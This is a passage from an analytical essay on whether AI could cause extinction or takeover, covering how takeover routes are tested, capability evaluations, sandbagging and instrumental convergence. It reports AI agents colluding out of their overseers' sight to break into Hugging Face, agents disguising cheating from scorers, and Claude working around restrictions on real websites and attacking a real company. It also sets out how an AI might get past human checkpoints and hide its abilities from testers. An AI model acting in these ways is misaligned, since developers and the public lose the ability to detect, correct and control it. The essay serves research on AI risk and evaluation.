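The RAND team and the Observatory had very unequal burdens of proof. Let $F(R)$ mean that a given system can carry out route $R$ in given circumstances. Someone who says that the system could cause extinction has to show that

$$\exists R \; F(R)$$

and a single sound route is enough. Someone who says that it couldn't has to show that

$$\forall R \; \neg F(R)$$

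If the RAND team had refuted all three of their routes, they would have known only that $F$ is false for those three.

Routes that fail are still evidence, and stronger evidence if the search began with the most promising ones. RAND did choose threats that many people consider existential. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, lists much the same human-made dangers: nuclear weapons, engineered biology, climate change and environmental degradation, plus AI itself. But the Observatory was worried about methods that researchers haven't thought of.

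A bottleneck would rule out the unexamined routes too, much as the conservation of energy lets engineers dismiss a perpetual-motion machine without studying its gears. A proof of inability could then take this form:

1. Every route to outcome T includes step B.
2. The system can't carry out B in circumstances S.
3. Therefore the system can't bring about T in S.

RAND's work suggests a bottleneck for extinction, since every route has to reach people who are scattered, forewarned and hiding. That requirement is hard to deny, but an AI might be able to meet it. Manufactured greenhouse gases would reach everyone if an AI could get them made, and an AI with permanent control could take as long as it liked. The bottleneck doesn't apply to takeover, because a few thousand people living in remote valleys would prevent extinction but couldn't take power back from an AI that ran everything else.

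### An AI that needs people

Dependence on human labour looks like a better bottleneck. In Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, a conflict with a superintelligence might end with everyone falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would probably doom itself too, because people run and repair the grid that powers it. Its chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage has only a few important firms, spread around the world, and engineers pass much of the skill to one another without writing it down.

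An AI might learn to do all this itself, but it couldn't be sure it had succeeded without practice. AI Impacts argues that people could notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they could notice one hiding its intentions. The AI could instead force or persuade the existing experts to keep working until it had their skills. That would require the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, which is harder than winning over a few people it chose.

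A system that didn't care about surviving wouldn't have this problem. AI Impacts answers that the scenario assumes an AI with long-term goals, which has to survive to pursue them, and that without such goals it would have less reason to kill everyone. That answer applies to most takeover scenarios, but not to ones in which the AI is suicidal or carries out a suicidal person's wishes.

One commenter complained that the author hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious partial solutions. The complaint has some merit. An AI that could manage with 1% of the world's chips wouldn't have to replace them soon. If chips failed at random after six years on average, 1% would still be working after about 28 years. Ageing would shorten that. The public grid would stop much earlier, so the AI would need its own power supply, though a fairly small one.

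Practice would also not necessarily expose the AI. Chipmakers and power companies have good commercial reasons to automate, so they may pay for the practice themselves, and nobody would find it suspicious.

Dependence on human maintainers is therefore a strong obstacle to sudden extinction in the near future but a weak obstacle to takeover, because an AI in control can keep its maintainers alive. How long it will remain an obstacle is disputed. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI, thinks AIs might never reach that point. The two debate the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, focusing mainly on humanoid robots, unwritten skills and the profit motive. Any argument that relies on this dependence needs an estimate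 of how long it will last.

### Chances to intervene

Many sceptics expect people to stop a dangerous AI along the way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from public remarks. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Blake Richards and colleagues said a superintelligence would need people as we need plants for oxygen. They thought it would have to preserve us until the whole economy ran without human labour, and that we would have many opportunities to reconsider before then. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

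In the reconstructed version, a superintelligence becomes a threat only after people build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it have dangerous weapons, and then fail to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these steps, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work. Like Karnofsky, they think AIs could earn money, break into computer systems (including those that control weapons) and spread to many sites. They add that a superintelligence might become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great harm. They think the earliest checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise in advance that a system would be dangerous and agree not to build it. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading AI laboratory joined.

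Their reply on the later checkpoints depends on the AI being superintelligent, which is fair against sceptics who have granted that for the sake of argument. An author whose route needs only human-level systems can't use this reply, and has to explain how those systems get past each checkpoint. The failed pause suggests that people may not use a chance they have, which matters because a route's success depends on what people would do.

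Several chances are worth much more than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose that people stop the AI at each of $n$ checkpoints with probability $q$, unless something disables every checkpoint at once, which happens with probability $c$. For example, the AI might stay hidden throughout. It then gets through with probability

$$c + (1-c)(1-q)^n$$

If five checkpoints each stop the AI half the time and have no weakness in common, the AI gets past all five about 3% of the time. If there is a 20% chance of a shared weakness that lets the AI past every checkpoint, it succeeds 22.5% of the time, and adding more checkpoints barely helps.

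The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, which would give people time to act if they detected it early. But a gradual process may have no obvious point at which a government decides it must act, and its remaining options get worse as time passes. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last-resort measures against an AI that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. The first two would cut off services that people need, so leaders would have reason to hesitate.

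Researchers can study that hesitation directly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to assess what the attack meant for the country, then discuss and recommend a response. A route that gives governments a day to react is far stronger if groups like these usually need a week to decide.

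### Pathways and barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki combine these questions in what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach. They break a route into transitions and ask what could block each one. In a typical catastrophic route, an AI's action has serious real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what matters. Each transition needs its own evidence. Chin's method is similar but simpler. It traces a hazard, usually something a model can do, to an event and then to the harm.

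Sienicki and Sienicki's barriers for an AI that pursues the wrong goals are alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally survival or recovery. Some routes bypass some of these barriers. For example, a system can help a murderous user without any failure of alignment with that user's wishes. Several barriers can also fail together if they depend on the same institution or the same mistaken assumption.

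The approach identifies narrower quantities that researchers can measure, but it doesn't estimate the risk of extinction. These quantities include the chance of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour while a response can still work, the chance of stopping that behaviour once it is detected, and the chance of preserving or restoring essential services after a given disruption. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against applying such results to very different conditions. If a city recovers from a blackout with help from its neighbours, that is little evidence that it could recover if the power failed everywhere.

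Adding the lessons of the RAND case turns the approach into a procedure for testing a route. The checks that need the fewest assumptions about the AI come early.

1. Fix the system, the circumstances and the outcome. Test extinction and takeover separately, because an obstacle to one may not matter for the other.
2. Give the AI every tool the route calls for, and ask whether the outcome follows. The nuclear route fails here, since all the world's warheads would probably leave survivors. The greenhouse route passes.
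3. Write down every step from the AI's starting position to the outcome. Beside each, name the barrier, the people or machines that maintain it, and the evidence that the AI could get past it.
4. Look for common causes. If one leak would expose the whole plan, the route is weaker than its separate steps suggest. If one deception would defeat all the safeguards, the defence is weaker than it looks.
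5. Follow the AI past its apparent victory. Find out what it runs on a day, a year and ten years later, and whether the outcome requires it to keep running.
6. Try to repair the route. Someone who wants it to work should spend as long getting round the barriers as the critics spent finding them. A barrier that an obvious change of plan avoids has defeated only a draft.
7. Record where the route stopped, whether other routes have to pass the same barrier, and what would remove it. For the greenhouse route, the record would be that the gases would probably be enough, but that nobody has explained how an AI would get them made without people finding out.

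## Comparing the assumed capabilities with measured ones

A route can get past every barrier on paper and still call for a system that nobody has built. Authors often describe that system only as "sufficiently capable", which gives a critic nothing to measure. The routes discussed so far draw on six abilities, and we can turn each into a question that an experiment could answer:

- Long autonomous work: how long a project, measured by the time a skilled person would need, can the system finish without help, and how often?
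- Breaking into computer systems: which defended systems can it get into, and does anyone notice?
- Persuasion: how many people can it talk into doing something that costs them something?
- Acquiring resources: if it starts with $1,000 and an internet connection, how much money and computing power does it control a year later?
- Coordination among copies: can 1,000 copies agree on a plan and divide the work without a human organiser?
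- Scientific design: how many of its designs work when somebody builds them, and how many rounds of testing does it need?

Capability test results help assess a lower-bound argument only if the test resembles the takeover route the argument describes. If a model breaks into an unguarded practice server in an hour, that doesn't establish that it could break into a bank's systems.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

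Succeeding at a task in a fair test shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may also be capable and have been held back by poor tools, too small a budget or unclear instructions. Elicitation is the effort to remove such obstacles and get the model's best performance. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spends part of each evaluation on elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first try a model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in the real test.

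Six runs are enough to show that a model can do a task, but too few to show that it can't. If it fails all six, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A takeover route that allows many attempts can work with a far lower rate. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

Testers have to check successes too, because a model can pass by cheating. METR searches its runs for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR counts them.

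A model can also have abilities that ordinary tests don't reveal. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Testers without the password would have badly underestimated these models, but further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability.

### What an inability argument has to add

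Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which name levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer who argues that a new model is below such a level is making an inability argument. Write $m$ for the model's measured performance, $c$ for the best performance that anyone could get from it, and $g$ for the most that weak elicitation or sandbagging could have hidden. If the successes are genuine,

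$$m \le c \le m + g$$

A test gives a model's measured capability, $m$, which is enough for a lower-bound argument. A developer making an inability argument has to show that $m + g$ is below the level in question, where $g$ is the amount by which the test understates what the model can do. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that $g$ is small, such as evidence that its testers used good tools, large budgets and extra training, and that they looked for signs of sandbagging. It should also leave a margin for better tools that users may build after release. Finally, it has to explain why a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task. The best reason is that the test is easier than the real task or is a necessary step in it.

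METR tried to supply some of this evidence for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that it probably wasn't sandbagging, and also found many cases of cheating. Such evidence is reliable only as long as a model's written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. Anthropic (2025) included a sandbagging evaluation and a discussion of elicitation when it argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage.

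Full automation of AI research and development is one threshold in use in 2026. Anthropic's system card (safety document) for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a summary in which METR (2026) judged that the model was unlikely to have reached this threshold, but that this was uncertain. METR had API access to the model and some information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

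The same summary rates the model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well at training a small language model quickly on a limited budget and because of what Anthropic told METR. One good result is substantial evidence for a claim like that, but no single result could show that the model is unable to automate a whole field of research.

METR later got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them. A developer's threshold also isn't the capability threshold $C^*$ for takeover. A model might be able to take over without being able to automate AI research, and being able to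 automate it might not be enough.

### Long projects

METR measures long autonomous work with what it calls a time horizon. Its staff pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then fit a curve to a model's results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

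$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can run. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models reach a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about October 2028.

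An agent that writes software can usually try again after a failure, but one that is hiding from its developer may get caught the first time it makes a mistake, so a 50% success rate would be poor for a takeover. If $b$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. On a 2,000-hour project, it succeeds about once in 75 attempts.

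The horizon estimates are rough. METR (2026) put only 31 of the 228 tasks in its previous test at eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks, so it needed harder ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size matters a great deal to a claim about what models can do today, but at the current pace it would move the date of a 2,000-hour horizon by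 only about four months.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

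The bigger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Their instructions are clear, and a computer can check most of the answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google.

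A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Closing it could take longer, because Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The internal figures are probably the better guide for most of a takeover route, because running a secret organisation comes without clear instructions and the organiser may not learn for months whether a decision was right. Breaking into a computer is more like METR's tasks, since the attacker finds out at once whether it worked.

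Research also takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgment is improving as well. A year earlier, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". In scientific design, the best laboratory evidence is still that models can design small proteins that attach to a target.

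### Breaking codes

RSA, a common method of encrypting data and signing documents, is secure because nobody knows a fast way to split a very large number into its prime factors. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in an old version with 1024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that one makes it easier to forge signatures and the other to factor keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against both.

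These results are impressive as research but of modest use to an attacker. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the attack cuts computing costs 3.5-fold and needs about four billion queries to forge a single signature. At a thousand queries a second, the attacker would have to send requests constantly for 46 days, so whoever holds the key would have plenty of time to notice.

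*AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes an earlier result that depended less on people. Claude Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest test version, recovering a secret key now takes about $2^{38}$ operations instead of $2^{64}$, a 67-million-fold reduction. The model's developer reported the weakness, and HAWK's designers confirmed it and withdrew the scheme from a US government evaluation, so nobody will rely on HAWK in that form.

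In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects much of the internet. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that the German government's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) quoted a cryptographer who said that a forthcoming Anthropic paper was "very significant" but no threat to RSA. As of 30 November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented. The ability to break RSA would make many routes to takeover much easier, but a lower-bound argument shouldn't assume it until somebody shows a broken key.

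### Persuading people and earning money

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion so far. It tested how well 19 language models could change the views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models more persuasive by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring the message to the listener made little difference.

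When the researchers combined the most effective methods, a conversation moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The gains from training and instructions also show how much elicitation matters, since testing only the ordinary models would have underestimated how persuasive they could be.

In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger, Francesco Salvi and colleagues, persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for human persuaders, who could earn bonuses for doing well. Newer models are probably better at this, but the result still holds as a minimum.

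Neither experiment asked anyone to do something dangerous or illegal. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help an AI seize power, an AI that asked ten million people would gain a thousand recruits but reveal its plan to 9,999,000 others. Using unwitting helpers would avoid that problem, but the AI would have to deceive them for months, not just persuade them in one conversation.

The evidence on acquiring resources is much thinner. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and lost money. Anthropic thought better tools and instructions would fix many of Claude's mistakes, and a second phase with newer models went considerably better, so the first month was a poor guide to what such a system could do. But selling snacks to people who want the experiment to work is much easier than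 secretly accumulating a large amount of money.

### Coordination: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, using about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

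The agents organised quickly. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 had posted replies or messages of their own. One agent took over the work of another that had the same task but a smaller budget, and went on to direct much of the shared research. Some agents agreed to end their runs early so that the rest could learn from the result. When one found a way to make progress against Hugging Face, hundreds followed within hours.

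About 58% of the agents that communicated joined the attack, and they kept up joint projects for days. This is the best evidence yet that copies can work together without a human organiser, an assumption Karnofsky mostly left open.

But the circumstances favoured cooperation. Almost all of the agents had tasks from the same hacking test, and they couldn't solve many of these in the intended way, so they shared a problem and could use one another's discoveries. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring worked. An internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Copies with unrelated jobs would have less in common. Even here, not all of the agents joined in, and at least one judged the activity malicious and kept away.

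Some agents tried to disguise their cheating in the transcripts, though they mostly seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely people. Such disguises matter for inability arguments because developers often rely on transcripts to show that a model isn't holding back.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so METR and Redwood didn't assess how well the company's safeguards worked. In a separate presentation, OpenAI described agents using unsanctioned message boards since May. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones. Without such investigations, outsiders don't learn how hard it was for the agents to do what they did.

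### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

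According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, and two months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed and reported the incident. Filling in a web form takes very little skill, so the case is almost no evidence about capability. It is more useful as evidence about defenders, because a takeover route that requires a few weeks without detection looks more plausible if a leading developer can miss something for two months. The comparison is limited, though, because people look much harder for an attack than for a stray web form submission.

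The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* covers a different group of incidents, in which four models reached the open internet during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had connected it by mistake. The models were also running without the safeguards built into Anthropic's released products. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another model published a malicious software package. These incidents show that such models have at least some of the skill needed to attack real targets and will do so when they mistake them for practice ones, but not what they would do if they knew the targets were real.

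### From measured abilities to takeover

| Premise | Evidence | What it supports | What is still missing for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can work alone on long projects | METR: 50% success on tasks of up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | More than three working days of well-defined software work | Months or years of messy work in which one mistake may end the attempt |
| It can break into computer systems | Google DeepMind on RSA, Claude on HAWK, the Hugging Face break-in | Finding weaknesses that experts missed and getting into a real company | Keeping access while defenders search for the intruder, and turning it into physical power |
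| It can persuade people | The experiments on political issues and quiz answers | Changing opinions, and beating paid human persuaders in a short conversation | Getting people to take serious risks and keep quiet for months |
| It can acquire resources | Project Vend | Running a small shop with help | Holding large amounts of money and hardware that the owner wants back |
| Its copies can coordinate | About 1,200 agents communicated and 700 joined an attack | Joint work for several days by agents with similar tasks | Far more copies, with different tasks, acting together against organised opponents |
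| It can design new technology | Proteins that attach to a target; METR's evaluation-design tasks | Designing simple parts, with weaker research judgment | A complete working device, and a laboratory to test it in |

The cyber evidence is the strongest because it includes an actual attack on a company. The evidence on resources is the weakest, possibly only because few people have run the experiment. Every entry in the third column is a minimum, so a better test could narrow a gap without any new model.

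The rows also describe different systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human persuaders, Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK, and an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the work at Hugging Face. A route to takeover needs all of its abilities in one system or in several that work together. Newer general-purpose models can usually do most of what older ones could, so this is a smaller problem than it would be if each result came from a specialised program. But assigning each step to the model that has done best at it means assuming that models from rival companies would work together. The agents at Hugging Face all came from one developer, so that case does not show such cooperation.

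## From "could" to "would": motive, opportunity and the possibility objection

According to the possibility objection, lower-bound arguments show that a catastrophe is possible but give little reason to think it more likely. A critic could accept that a future model might have all six of these abilities at the level a takeover requires, and still ask why that should worry anyone. Any pharmacist could poison customers and any bus driver could steer into a crowd, but people still use pharmacies and buses because the ability to do harm is a poor guide to whether someone will do it.

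In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says that money would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a lower-bound argument doesn't show that an AI would take over, even with the added premise that power would be useful to it.

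Yudkowsky (2006) had already named this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, in the draft that contains the early version of his nanotechnology route. Someone notices that a smarter mind could make a bigger cheesecake and concludes that superintelligence will fill the future with city-sized cheesecakes, without asking whether it would want to make any. His first example is the claim that a powerful enough AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build one. He adds in brackets the missing premise that the AI would also have to decide to do it. The same premise is missing from his next example, that AI could save millions of lives with new medical technologies, so we should build it.

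Still, "almost where it was" is too strong for some readers. Whatever else is true,

$$P(\text{takeover}) \le P(\text{some AI system is able to take over})$$

Anyone who felt safe only because they thought AI would always be too weak needs another reason to feel safe if a lower-bound argument is sound. The argument changes nothing for someone who already expected very capable AI and trusted its motives. The comparison with pharmacists, who could poison people but rarely do, is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a country survives an occasional poisoning but nobody recovers from a takeover. A few pharmacists have poisoned people, and in a country with enough of them, another eventually will.

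### What has to be added

For a takeover to happen, five things have to be true:

- Someone builds a system with the ability.
- It has goals that a takeover would serve.
- It has access to whatever its route calls for, such as servers, money or people.
- It judges an attempt worthwhile.
- Nobody stops it.

The route to takeover in a lower-bound argument depends on assumptions about what access the AI will have and how much resistance it will face. Someone still has to show that those assumptions will hold for a real system.

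Thorstad sets out an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that covers most of the list. Carlsmith argues that powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. He expects aligned agents, which have the goals we want, to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, this will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, and that will be a catastrophe. A lower-bound argument supports the claim that power-seeking can grow that far. It doesn't show how hard alignment is, or whether misaligned systems will seek power at all.

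### Why an AI might want power

The usual argument for motive is instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources, survival and freedom of action help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may seek them. An AI that runs a railway and an AI that proves theorems would both do better with more computers, and neither could do its job if someone switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the thesis its standard form in 2012, inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.

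Thorstad thinks that people run three claims together here:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Hardly anyone disputes that power helps in achieving goals. Most people also seek some power, for example by working for a salary, but very few try to gain permanent control over everyone else, and most would find the prospect unappealing. An argument that AI would take over has to show that it would seek this kind of control. Evidence that power is useful, or that agents seek some of it, doesn't establish that. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, says that knowing the direction of a motive but not its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

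Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power, by counting the options that power keeps open. In a simplified version of a 2021 argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent has one possible future if it is switched off and many, say nine, if it stays on. If its preferences are random, its favourite of the ten futures will be one of those nine 90% of the time, so most such agents would avoid being switched off.

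Thorstad answers by changing what the off switch does. Suppose it sends the agent to "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states, counting states implies that about 91% of agents will go there. Either that prediction is right and the danger has an easy fix, or it is silly, because any sensible agent would see that the 90 states are much the same, and counting was a poor guide to begin with. Similarly, Thorstad says that there are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, so he would probably harm her if his values had been shuffled at random, which they were not.

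Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles with known odds, and asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals. If one option leaves open every result that another does, and more, it is at least as good for every goal.

But for many pairs of options, which one confers more useful power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between a ban and a boost. The ban lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The boost lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes should take the ban, which guarantees one it likes, while the boost gives it only an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that likes just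 one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. The claim that an agent will seek power therefore doesn't predict which of the two it will choose.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will, is an exception. Whatever an agent's goal, no option is better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life. So the case that an AI would have a motive to take power is stronger when the lower-bound argument involves a more capable AI.

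Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Their goals come from training, which sometimes goes wrong. Thorstad mentions a program that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered. It lost reward for any dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program was supposed to use keys to open chests but learned to collect the keys for their own sake. But these were very simple systems, and a system can be slightly misaligned without being dangerous, for instance by caring a little too much about green tea. Thorstad doubts that a language model would make errors on the scale a takeover needs. He told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused for sensible moral reasons.

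That answer is good evidence that the model understands morality, but much weaker evidence that it would act morally, since people who commit fraud understand morality too. Thorstad is right, though, that nobody has shown how ordinary training errors would grow into indifference to what happens to humanity.

An AI's motive to seek power also depends on how far ahead its goals reach. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for AI Impacts, Katja Grace observes that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game raising money to invest in better chess-playing. She suspects there may be limited commercial demand for systems with very long-term goals. But a job like managing a pension or growing a company over five years already leaves time to gain power and use it.

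The behaviour of current models adds a little evidence about motive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face sought access they didn't have, mostly because it would help them with a test. This is evidence that models pursue useful means without permission, but not that any of them want lasting control over people. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret because, as Karnofsky suggested, a model that wanted to take over might behave well while it waited.

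### The argument from search

An asteroid could end civilisation, but it would hit Earth only by chance. Karnofsky points out in the Cold Takes essay that civilisation has lasted for thousands of years, so natural events that could end it must be rare. That record is much less reassuring about something that makes plans. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Molecules combined at random would almost never form one, but Corollas are common because designers set out to make a car.

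According to the argument from search, a capable agent that wants to take over will look for ways to do it, however rare they are, so for such an agent "a route exists" comes close to "it will find one". Suppose one plan in a million would work. A process that stumbles into a single plan has a one-in-a-million chance of picking one that works. An agent that thinks through a million random plans has a 63% chance of coming across at least one, and with ten million plans the chance is above 99.99%.

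An agent searching for a plan also has to recognise a good one. Suppose about one plan in a million works, and the agent mistakenly approves one bad plan in a thousand. A million plans will then include about one that works and a thousand that only seem to, so whichever it picks will almost certainly fail. To do better, it has to test its ideas, and tests in the real world take time and may attract attention. Search is therefore most dangerous where an agent can test its ideas in private, as when it looks for a flaw in software it has a copy of, and much less dangerous where success depends on how people or chemicals will behave.

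Some systems, which Grace calls "weak pseudo-agents", push towards a result without searching for new ways to reach it. For example, a robot made of a huge number of fixed reactions could keep a house tidy without ever considering taking over the power grid. She thinks buyers may prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Companies have since put many agents to work on long tasks that require planning, which weakens her point somewhat. But an agent can plan well and still miss an option. In a 2025 essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking, Carlsmith notes that a model's search may leave out rogue plans, even ones it would have rated highly.

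MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives a version of the argument in which the danger lies in the plans themselves, so the system doesn't need to be hostile to people. If someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain, MIRI expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats.

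The thought experiment may well be right about random plans, but developers train systems on human writing and human feedback, then discard those that behave badly. MIRI answers that current methods still produce systems closer to a random plan than to a civilisation of brilliant humans. Thorstad and the people he criticises have the same dispute about training, and the argument from search doesn't resolve it.

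### Whether an attempt is worth it

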